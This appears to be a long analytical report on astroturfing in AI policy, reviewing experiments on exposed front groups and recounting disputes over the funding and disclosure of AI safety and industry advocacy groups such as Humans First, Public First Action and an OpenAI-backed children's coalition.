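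In the first week the students rated one group, its sponsor and the issue on seven-point scales. In the third week they read a press release from the group, without knowing who the sponsor was. In the fourth they read a news story that named the sponsor and explained what the group was really for.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | At the start | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
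| Group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Support for government action on the issue | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |

The deception worked until the students found out. Exposure then left the group's credibility 0.6 points below its starting level, about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). The change from the starting level accounted for 21% to 36% of the variance in ratings of the group's reputation, credibility and citizenship. The sponsors lost about half a standard deviation of credibility, although the campaign had not measurably improved their standing. The students' opinion on the issue returned almost to where it began, so they seem to have rejected the group's argument without turning further against its position. But they had disagreed with that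 position from the start, and people who liked a group's cause might react differently.

All the students read the news story exposing the group, so there is no comparison group to show how the ratings would have moved without it. The researchers had also picked students who already favoured government action on the issue they would read about. People chosen for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time by chance, which may explain part of the fall in support after the press release. It can't explain why the group's credibility fell by almost a full point in a week. But the story told students that the group was deceptive, that a big company paid for it, and that it worked against the aim its name implied, and the results don't show which of these they minded most.

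These figures allow a rough estimate of whether concealment pays. The press release raised the group's credibility by 0.37 points and exposure left it 0.60 below the start. If $p$ is the chance of exposure, the expected change is

$$0.37(1-p)-0.60p$$

which turns negative once $p$ passes about 0.38. An honest group's press release would presumably have gained something too. Suppose it would have gained 0.20. Concealment is then the worse choice whenever the chance of exposure is above about 0.18. If Leicht is right that the truth comes out sooner or later, hiding a sponsor is a bad bet even for someone with no scruples, unless all they need is to win one vote before anyone finds out.

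Other experiments confirm that astroturfing can benefit a sponsor before it is exposed. In one on global warming, people who used astroturf websites became less certain about its causes and the human role in it than people who used grassroots websites. *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2020) studied the persuasive effects of fake pro-Russian comments on 2,353 people, as well as three ways of warning readers in advance. Pfau and colleagues had also tested a warning, giving some of their students a general notice about misleading front groups in the second week. After the press release, these students' support for government action averaged 5.45, against 5.13 for students who had read an irrelevant article. The warning protected their opinions a little but did not change what they thought of the group.

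In *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, Lock and Seele (2017) directly compared an astroturf campaign with a grassroots one. They gave business students at a German university one of two accounts each of a campaign against a referendum on executive pay. The astroturf account followed a real Swiss case, in which a student job agency advertised for people to open fake email accounts, pose as critical citizens and argue against the proposal online. In the grassroots account, a pro-business student association worked with an industry lobby to make the same case.

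On a seven-point scale, trust in the organisation averaged 2.82 for the astroturf account and 3.58 for the grassroots one, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. The gap in perceived authenticity was smaller (3.30 against 3.74) and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The paper's introduction mentions 138 students, but the method section gives 82 valid answers after the researchers dropped people who did not understand the text or failed quality checks. The statistical tests match the smaller number.

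With about 41 people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so small studies that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. The astroturf account also described paying students to invent identities, which is close to forgery, so participants were reacting to fake citizens as well as concealed money. Even the grassroots campaign's trust rating was below the middle of the scale.

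### How distrust spreads to other groups

Leicht worries less about the exposed group than about everyone else, including people who call on their own initiative. Edward Walker and Le tested that kind of spillover in *Poisoning the Well* (2022). In two survey experiments, participants learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front, for a corporation in one and for a think tank in the other. Trust in advocacy groups overall fell significantly in both experiments.

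Walker and Le call the mechanism categorical stigmatization. Most people can't investigate every group that asks for their support, so they rely on the kind of group it appears to be, and they usually trust advocacy groups to speak honestly for the people they claim to represent. A front group exploits that trust by copying the outward signs of a genuine group, such as a local name and a membership. Once people discover the deception, they trust those signs less, even when a genuine group displays them. Someone who used to think that one local group in twenty was a front might now suspect one in five, and will be warier of the next volunteer who knocks on the door, even if she comes from a genuine group.

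The experimenters also varied how they described the sponsor: as highly reputable, as having a low reputation, or with no mention of its reputation. They report the overall decline in trust without making an exception for reputable sponsors, so a foundation would be unwise to assume that its good name would protect other groups if it were caught running a front. But a statistically significant decline may not be large, and an experiment with one fictional revelation is weak evidence of how people respond after years of real ones.

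Some other findings are consistent with this mechanism. Research on institutions that the public sees as politicised has found distrust spreading from particular organisations to whole professions. In Lock and Seele's experiment, students who thought such lobbying was common trusted the organisation less, whichever account they had read, but this explained only about a tenth of the variation in trust. The researchers measured trust before asking how common the practice was, so some students may have called it common because they already disliked what they had read.

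If distrust does spread in this way, a hidden sponsor harms groups that had no say in the decision. The break-even calculation above doesn't include that harm, so a front that is worth the risk for its sponsor can still be a bad risk for the movement. Exposure of a front working for AI companies could, in the same way, lower trust in the safety groups that opposed it.

### Sponsors named from the start

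In the experiments so far, people learned about a sponsor because someone had exposed it. In summer 2016, researchers tested the effect of a news story that simply names a nonprofit's role. They showed 591 American adults a mock article about a state senator whose bill would tie colleges' funding to their performance. Some read that the Gates Foundation had created the bill, others that Complete College America, a specialist education nonprofit, had done so, and the rest read nothing about its origins. Half the versions also quoted a university president who attacked the bill.

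When nobody attacked the bill, disclosing a nonprofit's role in it improved readers' opinions. On five-point scales, readers who knew about the Gates Foundation's role rated the bill 0.53 points more important and 0.67 points more effective than readers who knew of no outside author, and were 0.44 points more willing to support the senator. Naming Complete College America raised these three ratings by 0.36 to 0.48 points, though two of the increases were only marginally significant.

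The university president's criticism eliminated these gains. Readers who saw it agreed more strongly that special interests had bought the senator if they also knew about the Gates Foundation's role. The difference was 0.36 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. The president had criticized only the policy, so readers became suspicious of the foundation without any prompting. The equivalent rise for Complete College America was 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. With only about 70 readers per version, the difference between the two organizations could also be chance, so these results don't establish that people resent famous, rich foundations more than obscure nonprofits.

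*Can interest groups shape public opinion?* (Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, 9,000 people in Germany and the United Kingdom. It covered two policies, a subsidy for electric cars and a carbon tax. Some respondents saw only a neutral description of the policy, and others saw a flyer or video in favour of it that named no supporter. The rest learned that Greenpeace backed the policy, either alone or alongside a coalition of business groups, unions and others, a public protest, or both.

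An unsigned flyer raised support for the subsidy about as much as any of the messages that named a group. Little worked for the tax, though videos raised stated support and Greenpeace's backing by itself made people more willing to send a supportive letter to the minister. A coalition was no more persuasive than Greenpeace alone on either policy. So naming a well-known campaign group seems to help or hurt surprisingly little. But Greenpeace was speaking for itself, so respondents knew who wanted the policy and did not have to wonder whether someone else was paying for Greenpeace's support.

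In the same experiment, participants' estimates of public support for the electric-car policy rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points when a named group backed it, and three of the four increases were statistically significant. Astroturfing exploits this tendency to treat a group's message as evidence of what others think, even though the message contains no data on public opinion.

Disclosure can still make a message less effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence on their policy views. On average, participants agreed more that organisations campaigning in this way should be publicly accountable (4.37) than that they were untrustworthy (3.07) or were harming their own causes (3.09). These are overall averages, not effects of the disclosure. They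 suggest that people can want a campaigner to answer for its methods without considering it untrustworthy. The disclosure concerned intent, so a group that reveals a donor may get a different reaction.

### Accusations of secret backing

An accusation can damage a group whether or not the group has hidden anything. Chow and Levin (2025) tested accusations of foreign backing on 2,563 American adults in 2020 and 2,664 Canadians in 2021. All participants read about an imaginary protest of some 5,000 people against an oil pipeline. About two-thirds then read that their country's intelligence agencies were either 75% or 100% certain that Saudi Arabia, Norway or Russia had given the protest's leaders money or training. The others read that there had been no interference.

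The accusation raised the share of people who strongly agreed that the government should arrest and restrain the protesters, by 6.8 percentage points in the United States and 8.4 in Canada. The share who strongly agreed that it should give in to their demands fell by 5.1 and 3.7 points. Respondents also doubted that the protesters were committed to their stated aims. The results did not detectably differ between protesters from an environmental group and those from a Black or Indigenous rights group.

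According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Chow and Levin found that people's reaction did not depend on the timing of foreign help, the type of help or the country accused of providing it. They had expected people to be more forgiving when help arrived after a protest had begun, because the original anger would then be real, and had expected money to do more harm than training. If the findings also hold for domestic funders, truthfully saying that a group began with volunteers and took grants later will be a weaker defence than the group hopes, and training volunteers will be no safer than paying them.

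The most committed environmentalists were among the harshest critics of the accused group, along with strong nationalists. The Review suggests that they reacted strongly because they were true believers. An AI safety group might likewise lose the support of the people who care most about its cause after a funding scandal.

These effects probably overstate what an ordinary accusation does. The accusation in the story came from intelligence agencies, which have more authority than a rival lobbyist, and they said the foreign power wanted to sabotage domestic fossil fuel production to benefit its own companies. The comparison group read an explicit statement that the protest was clean. The results therefore compare an accused movement with a cleared one, and that difference is probably larger than the difference between an accused movement and one nobody has asked about.

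None of these experimenters accused a group and then showed the accusation to be false, so campaigners still don't know whether a good rebuttal fully restores trust. They can expect many people to be receptive to such accusations. In a survey of 1,086 Americans from October 2025, YouGov's *Democrats are more likely than Republicans to describe recent protests as peaceful* found that only 19% thought people at political protests in the United States were never paid to be there. The figure was 34% among Democrats and 3% among Republicans. Only 1% of Americans said that they had been paid to protest, and another 5% knew someone who had, so most people's suspicion must come from something other than experience. An accusation may be easy to believe but may also change little, because many listeners had already discounted the protest.

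### What carries over to AI safety groups

The findings about exposed fronts should apply fairly well to any AI safety group found to be a front. The main difference is the sponsor's motive. ExxonMobil wanted the opposite of what the National Wetlands Coalition's name implied, whereas a foundation that secretly set up a group to campaign for safety testing would want safety testing, so people might forgive it more readily. But in the think-tank experiment in *Poisoning the Well*, trust in other groups fell even though no company was behind the front, which is a reason not to count on that forgiveness.

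The experiments give less support to Leicht's view that a movement loses credibility even if nobody lied about who built it when the funding is philanthropic and open. In the Gates Foundation experiment, a very rich foundation's open involvement made a bill more popular until a university president attacked the bill. The comparison with Coefficient Giving is fairly close, because people associate both funders with a technology founder's fortune. The result isn't entirely reassuring, though, because AI policy already has well-financed opponents who can make similar attacks.

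However, the experiments mostly measure trust and persuasion, and Leicht's argument doesn't strictly require anyone to lose trust. As in the example of the state senator, a legislator learns little about a district from calls that a funded campaign could have produced anyway, even if the group behind them is honest. Disclosing the funding can protect the group's reputation, but it doesn't make the calls more informative.

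Partial disclosure falls between the cases that researchers have studied. A grant to PauseAI US may appear in a tax filing or a fundraising post that hardly any voters will read. When a newspaper reports the grant, most readers learn of it just as they would learn of a secret one. The group can reply that the information was already public, but nobody has tested whether readers accept that this differs from hiding the grant.

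Participants in these experiments read short texts because a researcher asked them to, and most gave their opinions soon afterwards. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that this setting makes people concentrate on messages they would normally skim or miss. Outside an experiment, exposing a hidden sponsor may therefore do less damage to each reader's trust, though opponents can repeat the exposure for months.

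Five versions of one news story would separate the effects. Each would describe the same fictional AI safety group lobbying for the same bill.

1. The story does not mention funding.
2. The group states that a foundation pays for its work.
3. A reporter reveals the foundation's grant, which the group had listed on its website.
4. A reporter reveals the same grant, which the group had concealed.
5. An opponent alleges secret funding, and a reporter investigates and finds none.

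Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of being funded, and comparing the third and fourth would measure the effect of deception. Comparing the fifth with the first would show how much a false accusation lowers ratings even after a rebuttal, and comparing the third with the second would show whether it matters who discloses the funding. Readers would rate the group, a second, unconnected AI safety group, and the bill, so that the results captured any spillover. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two versions, the researchers would need about 700 readers for each, or 3,500 in all. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed well over twice that number about electric cars and carbon taxes.

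## AI safety groups accused of astroturfing

Outside experiments, accusations of astroturfing usually combine a checkable fact about money with a claim about motives that is much harder to verify. AI safety groups have faced such accusations since at least 2023, before most of them were trying to mobilise the public.

### Congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow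 had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people funded in this way would steer Congress away from present harms and towards licences that only the largest companies could obtain. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide these ties.

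Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue any particular policy, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. He also argued that licensing would burden the richest companies most, and Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Other organisations also pay congressional fellows, which a 1970 law allows.

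Much of Politico's evidence was public. Horizon's website listed the fellows, and Open Philanthropy's said they would help draft legislation. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which makes the denials of screening seem slightly overstated. But this was hardly a loyalty test, since the same document said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows beyond a first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money still came from it.

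In April 2023, shortly after the think tank RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI risk, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of a policy network. He told them he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the proposal was not yet final.

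This was insider advocacy with incomplete disclosure, not astroturfing, because nobody presented the fellows as a grassroots movement. Later accusers took Politico's account of one fortune funding many separately named groups and applied it to groups that did claim to speak for the public.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism. The donors include Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and concludes that the movement is top-down. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited her work as proof that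 a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

In polling reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), 83% of respondents in China thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers may print, so the gap is very weak evidence that philanthropy influenced public opinion.

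A better test is whether Americans fear the things that the donors paid people to warn about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that Americans mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead. The Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk comes last among the public's concerns supports him. If philanthropists spent a billion dollars trying to make Americans afraid of extinction, they had little success. Sacks could reply that the money made people generally uneasy about AI and that they then began to worry about other things, but he would need different evidence for that.

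The billion dollars includes money for studying existential risk, so it was not a campaign budget either, and the map includes university laboratories and blogs. Such totals depend heavily on what the accuser counts. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, arrived at $5.9 billion over six years, but according to the Washington Examiner that figure includes funding for left-of-centre political causes and general grant-making.

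Adelstein called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He and Weiss-Blatt can both be largely right, since hundreds of organisations can share donors and vocabulary without anyone coordinating them. Weiss-Blatt is surely right that most of these organisations are not grassroots, but some, such as university laboratories, don't claim to be. An outside researcher was able to trace the donors' money, so they cannot have hidden it well.

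### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued a similar suspicion through the courts. Elon Musk had sued the company for straying from its nonprofit mission. Encode filed a brief supporting him, and several other nonprofits criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI then issued subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) cites an NBC News report that they went to Encode and six other nonprofits. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the opposition had "raised transparency questions about who was funding them" and about whether they had coordinated. The company's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question of who was really behind them, according to The Decoder's summary of a San Francisco Standard report.

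OpenAI asked for communications about Musk and about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which fits Kwon's explanation. It also asked Encode for private communications about SB 53, California's transparency bill, which a search for hidden donors does not obviously require. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes how a man brought legal papers one August evening to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company also wanted Johnston's communications with journalists.

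Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that Musk does not fund the group and that its staff have never spoken to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's account in *OpenAI #15*. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI received no subpoena, told Zeff that much of the field is also quite critical of Musk's AI company. Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine way to preserve evidence and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Zeff reports, however, that OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by writing it.

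Kwon's stated grounds were weak. Groups that monitor AI companies will object at about the same time when the best-known one restructures, because they are all reacting to the same news. Encode's brief was a fair reason to ask about its ties to Musk, but not evidence of a payment. Calvin's denial is also limited, since it rules out one donor without naming the others.

The subpoenas made many nonprofit leaders less open. They would speak to Zeff only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the press coverage.

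### Paid and trained video makers

Payments to online video makers come closer to astroturfing, because viewers tend to assume that a presenter they like has chosen the subject. Campaigners pay to reach a larger audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of YouTuber Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, that drew 1.8 million views.

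The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its digital media accelerator, whose application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

The organisations do this openly. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, discussed the strategy with the newspaper, and the Future of Life Institute advertises its programme. Green acknowledged the paid post and said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", which a paid spokesman would be unlikely to say.

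But most viewers don't read fundraising pages or the Inquirer, so the question has to be settled video by video. If the SciShow episode names its sponsor, its audience knows enough. The fellowship is harder to judge because a fellow working to a 60% quota may have no single sponsored video to label. Followers of a channel about romance novels could watch it turn to AI for two months without learning why. To show deception, a critic would need to check whether the fellows told their audiences about the arrangement.

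Sensational packaging is a separate complaint from astroturfing, and it can be made regardless of who paid for a video. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos, told the creators in Berkeley that his film about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The film then drew 10 million views.

### Humans First

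Humans First was easier to accuse of astroturfing than any of these. In the summer of 2025, Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, began talking with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), about a popular movement that would include Bannon's audience. In January 2026, Transformer reports, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated a California organisation that became Humans First. Members of CAIS also asked around for someone to lead the new group's conservative wing. Steinhauser suggested Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing.

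Humans First went public in March and held nine town halls in just over two weeks. In Florida, Kremer led a delegation to the state House speaker's office to demand a vote on an AI bill. In its invitation to a New York meeting on 17 March, the group urged people to "Be there at the start of a new movement!" It also complained that the conversation about AI had happened only in San Francisco and Washington, even though employees of a San Francisco nonprofit had just incorporated the group.

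A reporter for Spitfire News went to the New York meeting, in a church on the Upper West Side. More than fifty people came, and most seemed to be liberals. The three organisers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in a back corner. The speakers promoted a pledge by politicians to refuse money from "Big AI", a list of 11 companies that included Anthropic. Humans First described itself as grassroots, but when the reporter asked where its money came from, an organiser said CAIS had incubated it and it had since become independent.

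#### The Dossier's attack

That same month The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the group a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the right. It named Zhang and Agarwal as the incorporators and said they had not publicised their jobs at CAIS, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It added that the group's website did not mention its founders, and that its Instagram account had at first consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism. From this it concluded that Humans First was a vehicle for censoring what AI systems say.

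The Dossier has an interest in the dispute. According to Transformer, its publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, the dark-money group that backs the Trump administration's AI policy.

Even so, the main facts hold up. Transformer gives the same names and jobs, and it has no obvious reason to embarrass CAIS, since the two share a major funder. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that Fox News Digital found CAIS staff listed as the first employees in the incorporation records. The Dossier's figure for Coefficient Giving's support is also close to Transformer's.

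The claim about censorship has no comparable support. The Florida bill came from Ron DeSantis, the state's Republican governor, and would have required a parent's permission before a child could open an account with a chatbot companion. The pledge concerned campaign donations. The Spitfire News reporter did worry that age checks would force adults to hand over identity documents, but that is an objection about privacy.

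#### Whether the split proves astroturfing

In April Humans First made Kremer its chair and announced that it would now organise only conservatives and that its progressive staff would leave to form a separate organisation. The Dossier said this vindicated it. It argued that a genuine movement cannot change its ideology over a weekend because its members would revolt, and that Humans First had faced no internal backlash.

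There was a backlash. Allen, a co-founder, left because of the split. McCoy worked on the separation and then left as well, though his reasons are not public. Humans First also had no single ideology to change. Its left and right wings had separate leaders from the start, and the group split between them. The split would be evidence of astroturfing only if front groups broke up in this way more often than honest coalitions do, and honest coalitions of people who disagree about nearly everything often break up. It is also awkward evidence for The Dossier in particular, because attacks like its own probably helped to cause the split. The Dossier had treated the group's bipartisanship as a disguise in March, so it's hard to see what Humans First could have done in April that would have counted in the group's favour.

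The episode shows that a few people could redirect Humans First without consulting its members, probably because it had hardly any. That is good evidence that the group was not yet grassroots. The incorporation records are much better evidence of who set it up than the split is.

#### The group's answers

CAIS did not answer Transformer's questions. Jason Hausenloy, its policy lead, had earlier said in a personal capacity that Humans First was aligned with its mission. Kremer replied in the Washington Examiner in May that Moskovitz had not given money to CAIS for several years, that Humans First had already spun out when she joined, and that it had taken no money from him.

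Her first claim is exaggerated, since Coefficient Giving made its grants between November 2022 and early 2024. The second is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's account that people at CAIS were looking for someone to do her job. The third may be literally true, since the start-up money was a loan from CAIS, but Moskovitz's philanthropy had been one of CAIS's large donors. By the summer, Kremer was saying that the loan was still unpaid, but she declined to say how big it was. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked about other funders.

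In July, Townhall and The Daily Wire instead accused the group of being a left-wing network posing as conservative. Townhall pointed out that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of the group's protests against data centres. Logan Dobson of the consultancy Targeted Victory said that the protesters in one photograph were AI-generated, but this appears to be false. Fox News Digital reported, with better evidence, that footage from five of the protests showed few people.

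Transformer's reporter counted more than 30 people at a protest in New Jersey, including Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise it, had learned only that day who Kremer was. She had seen the protest advertised on Facebook, and there is no record that Humans First paid for the advert. The protesters were local campaigners rather than a hired crowd. They had joined a national day of protest but knew little about the group that had called it.

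In October, while touring 27 states by bus, Humans First still described itself as a "grassroots conservative organization". Yet Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026) quotes one of its advisers, Tom Gaitens, calling data centres "an apolitical issue".

Humans First was an incubated group that called itself grassroots before that was accurate. Whether it was also a front group depends on whether naming a sponsor only when asked counts as disclosure. The Spitfire News reporter asked and got a direct answer, but someone who had only read the invitation before coming to the church could reasonably feel misled.

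### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025 as a counterweight to Leading the Future. It is a dark-money group that funds three super PACs: Public First, the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican-leaning Defending Our Values. It does not present itself as a grassroots group, and its critics complain about where its money comes from.

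Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million. Newspapers took this to mean the company was paying for election adverts. Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the group to use the money to influence federal elections. Neither side had mentioned the restriction, and Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors.

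Astroturfing hides a sponsor, but here the silence made a sponsor look more committed than it was. Transformer wrote that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors believed the group was a match for Leading the Future. The restriction is also open to interpretation. The group ran adverts saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. These adverts do not necessarily count as election activity, because they never tell anybody how to vote.

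Once the restriction was public, it was clear that none of the $5.5 million or more that Public First Action had passed to its super PACs could have come from Anthropic. Other donors must have given the money, and the group would not name them. Transformer criticised it for this in April, pointing out that the group lists accountability and transparency as its top issue and demands both from AI companies. Public First Action's main opponent, Leading the Future, names every donor to its super PAC but also funds a dark-money group. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to one of the safety super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

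That is true of Washington, but it is a weak defence for a group that campaigns for openness. Transformer conceded that someone could consistently care more about disclosure by AI developers, which protects people from dangerous products, than about disclosure by political donors, which guards against corruption. Its criticism is still harder to dismiss than The Dossier's, because Transformer sympathises with the cause.

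By 30 June Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had announced only $20 million by then, which leaves about $60 million from other sources. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million, this time stating that the group could not use either gift to influence any federal, state or local election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more transparently. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) found his personal gift in the filings of the Public First super PAC, which may spend it on candidates. The $5.5 million is therefore an outdated minimum. In June, Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) still described millions from donors who were not publicly named.

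Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted spending up to late October and found that the networks around Public First and Leading the Future had put $50.7 million into the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Both were much less active after the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

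The adverts may mislead voters more than the missing names do. The Los Angeles Times describes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to big pharmaceutical companies and fighting for local jobs. The committees that run such adverts on both sides have names that don't mention AI. A voter could look up the committee and its donors and still not guess from the advert why the donors cared about the race.

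Some watchdogs do not see the safety side as a counterweight to industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the companies and executives that have given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms. Voters may well see two groups of AI companies fighting over the rules, and Public First Action's reliance on Anthropic makes that impression hard to dispel. But Anthropic was not a hidden sponsor, since it announced both gifts itself.

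### What makes a group look manufactured

Accusers repeatedly cited shared funders, sudden launches, identical wording, paid messengers and undisclosed jobs, though some of these are stronger evidence of astroturfing than others.

A shared funder comes up in nearly every case, but it is the weakest evidence of deception. When one donor dominates a field, most groups will share that donor, even if they all publish their accounts. To show deception, an accuser has to show that a group denied or hid the funding. Shared funding still matters to legislators, because six groups that depend on the same grants do not provide six independent opinions.

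A fast start is evidence of preparation. Humans First could not have held nine town halls in its first weeks without staff and money, and it was sensible to ask who provided them. Preparation is deceptive only when a group says or implies that it formed without help. Sudden enthusiasm can also be real, which was part of the dispute after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of astroturfing than it looks. Roytburg notes that the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. People who read the same book also come to talk alike. One man on his way to the New York town hall told Spitfire News that he had become interested after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Identical paragraphs or mistakes in two letters do show that somebody supplied a draft, but honest campaigns also supply form letters.

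Whether a paid message is advertising or deception depends on whether the audience knew about the payment. A presenter who conceals it deceives viewers, even if the presenter believes every word, because they think the presenter chose the subject when the sponsor did.

An undisclosed job is the most serious of these signs if the person posed as an ordinary member of the public. If The Dossier is right that Humans First's Instagram account showed mostly staff from allied nonprofits, and the account presented them as everyday people, that was small-scale astroturfing. The case of Zhang and Agarwal is less clear. They put their own names on the incorporation papers, which suggests they weren't trying to hide their involvement, but few people look up such papers before going to a town hall.

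## Hidden industry sponsors and the dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

AI companies and their political allies have made many of the accusations against safety groups, but in 2026 reporters found several pro-industry campaigns that concealed more than Humans First did. Much of the evidence comes from Model Republic, a news site run by the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. The Midas Project is itself an advocacy group with a stake in these disputes, but readers can often check its findings because its writers work from public posts, web links and source code. Its conclusions about who ordered or paid for the campaigns are less certain.

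### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy nonprofit, were backing rival ballot initiatives in California on children's use of AI. On 9 January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI's name was in the announcement's headline. OpenAI promised to spend $10 million on the measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

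Many child safety groups disliked the Act. In March a coalition that included EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, asked OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. According to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, the backers had already put the initiative on hold after meeting opponents in February, and were trying to negotiate with the legislature instead. They used the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition for this, which wrote to child safety groups around the country asking them to endorse a list of policy priorities.

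The San Francisco Standard found that several of these groups did not know OpenAI was behind the coalition. According to Futurism's account of the Standard's findings, lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it and OpenAI paid for it. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they learned this. Josh Golin of FairPlay for Kids found out before signing and declined to join. A blog post by the software seller Mysterium VPN, also drawing on the Standard, adds that neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI, and that emails sent in February described the initiative as sponsored by Common Sense.

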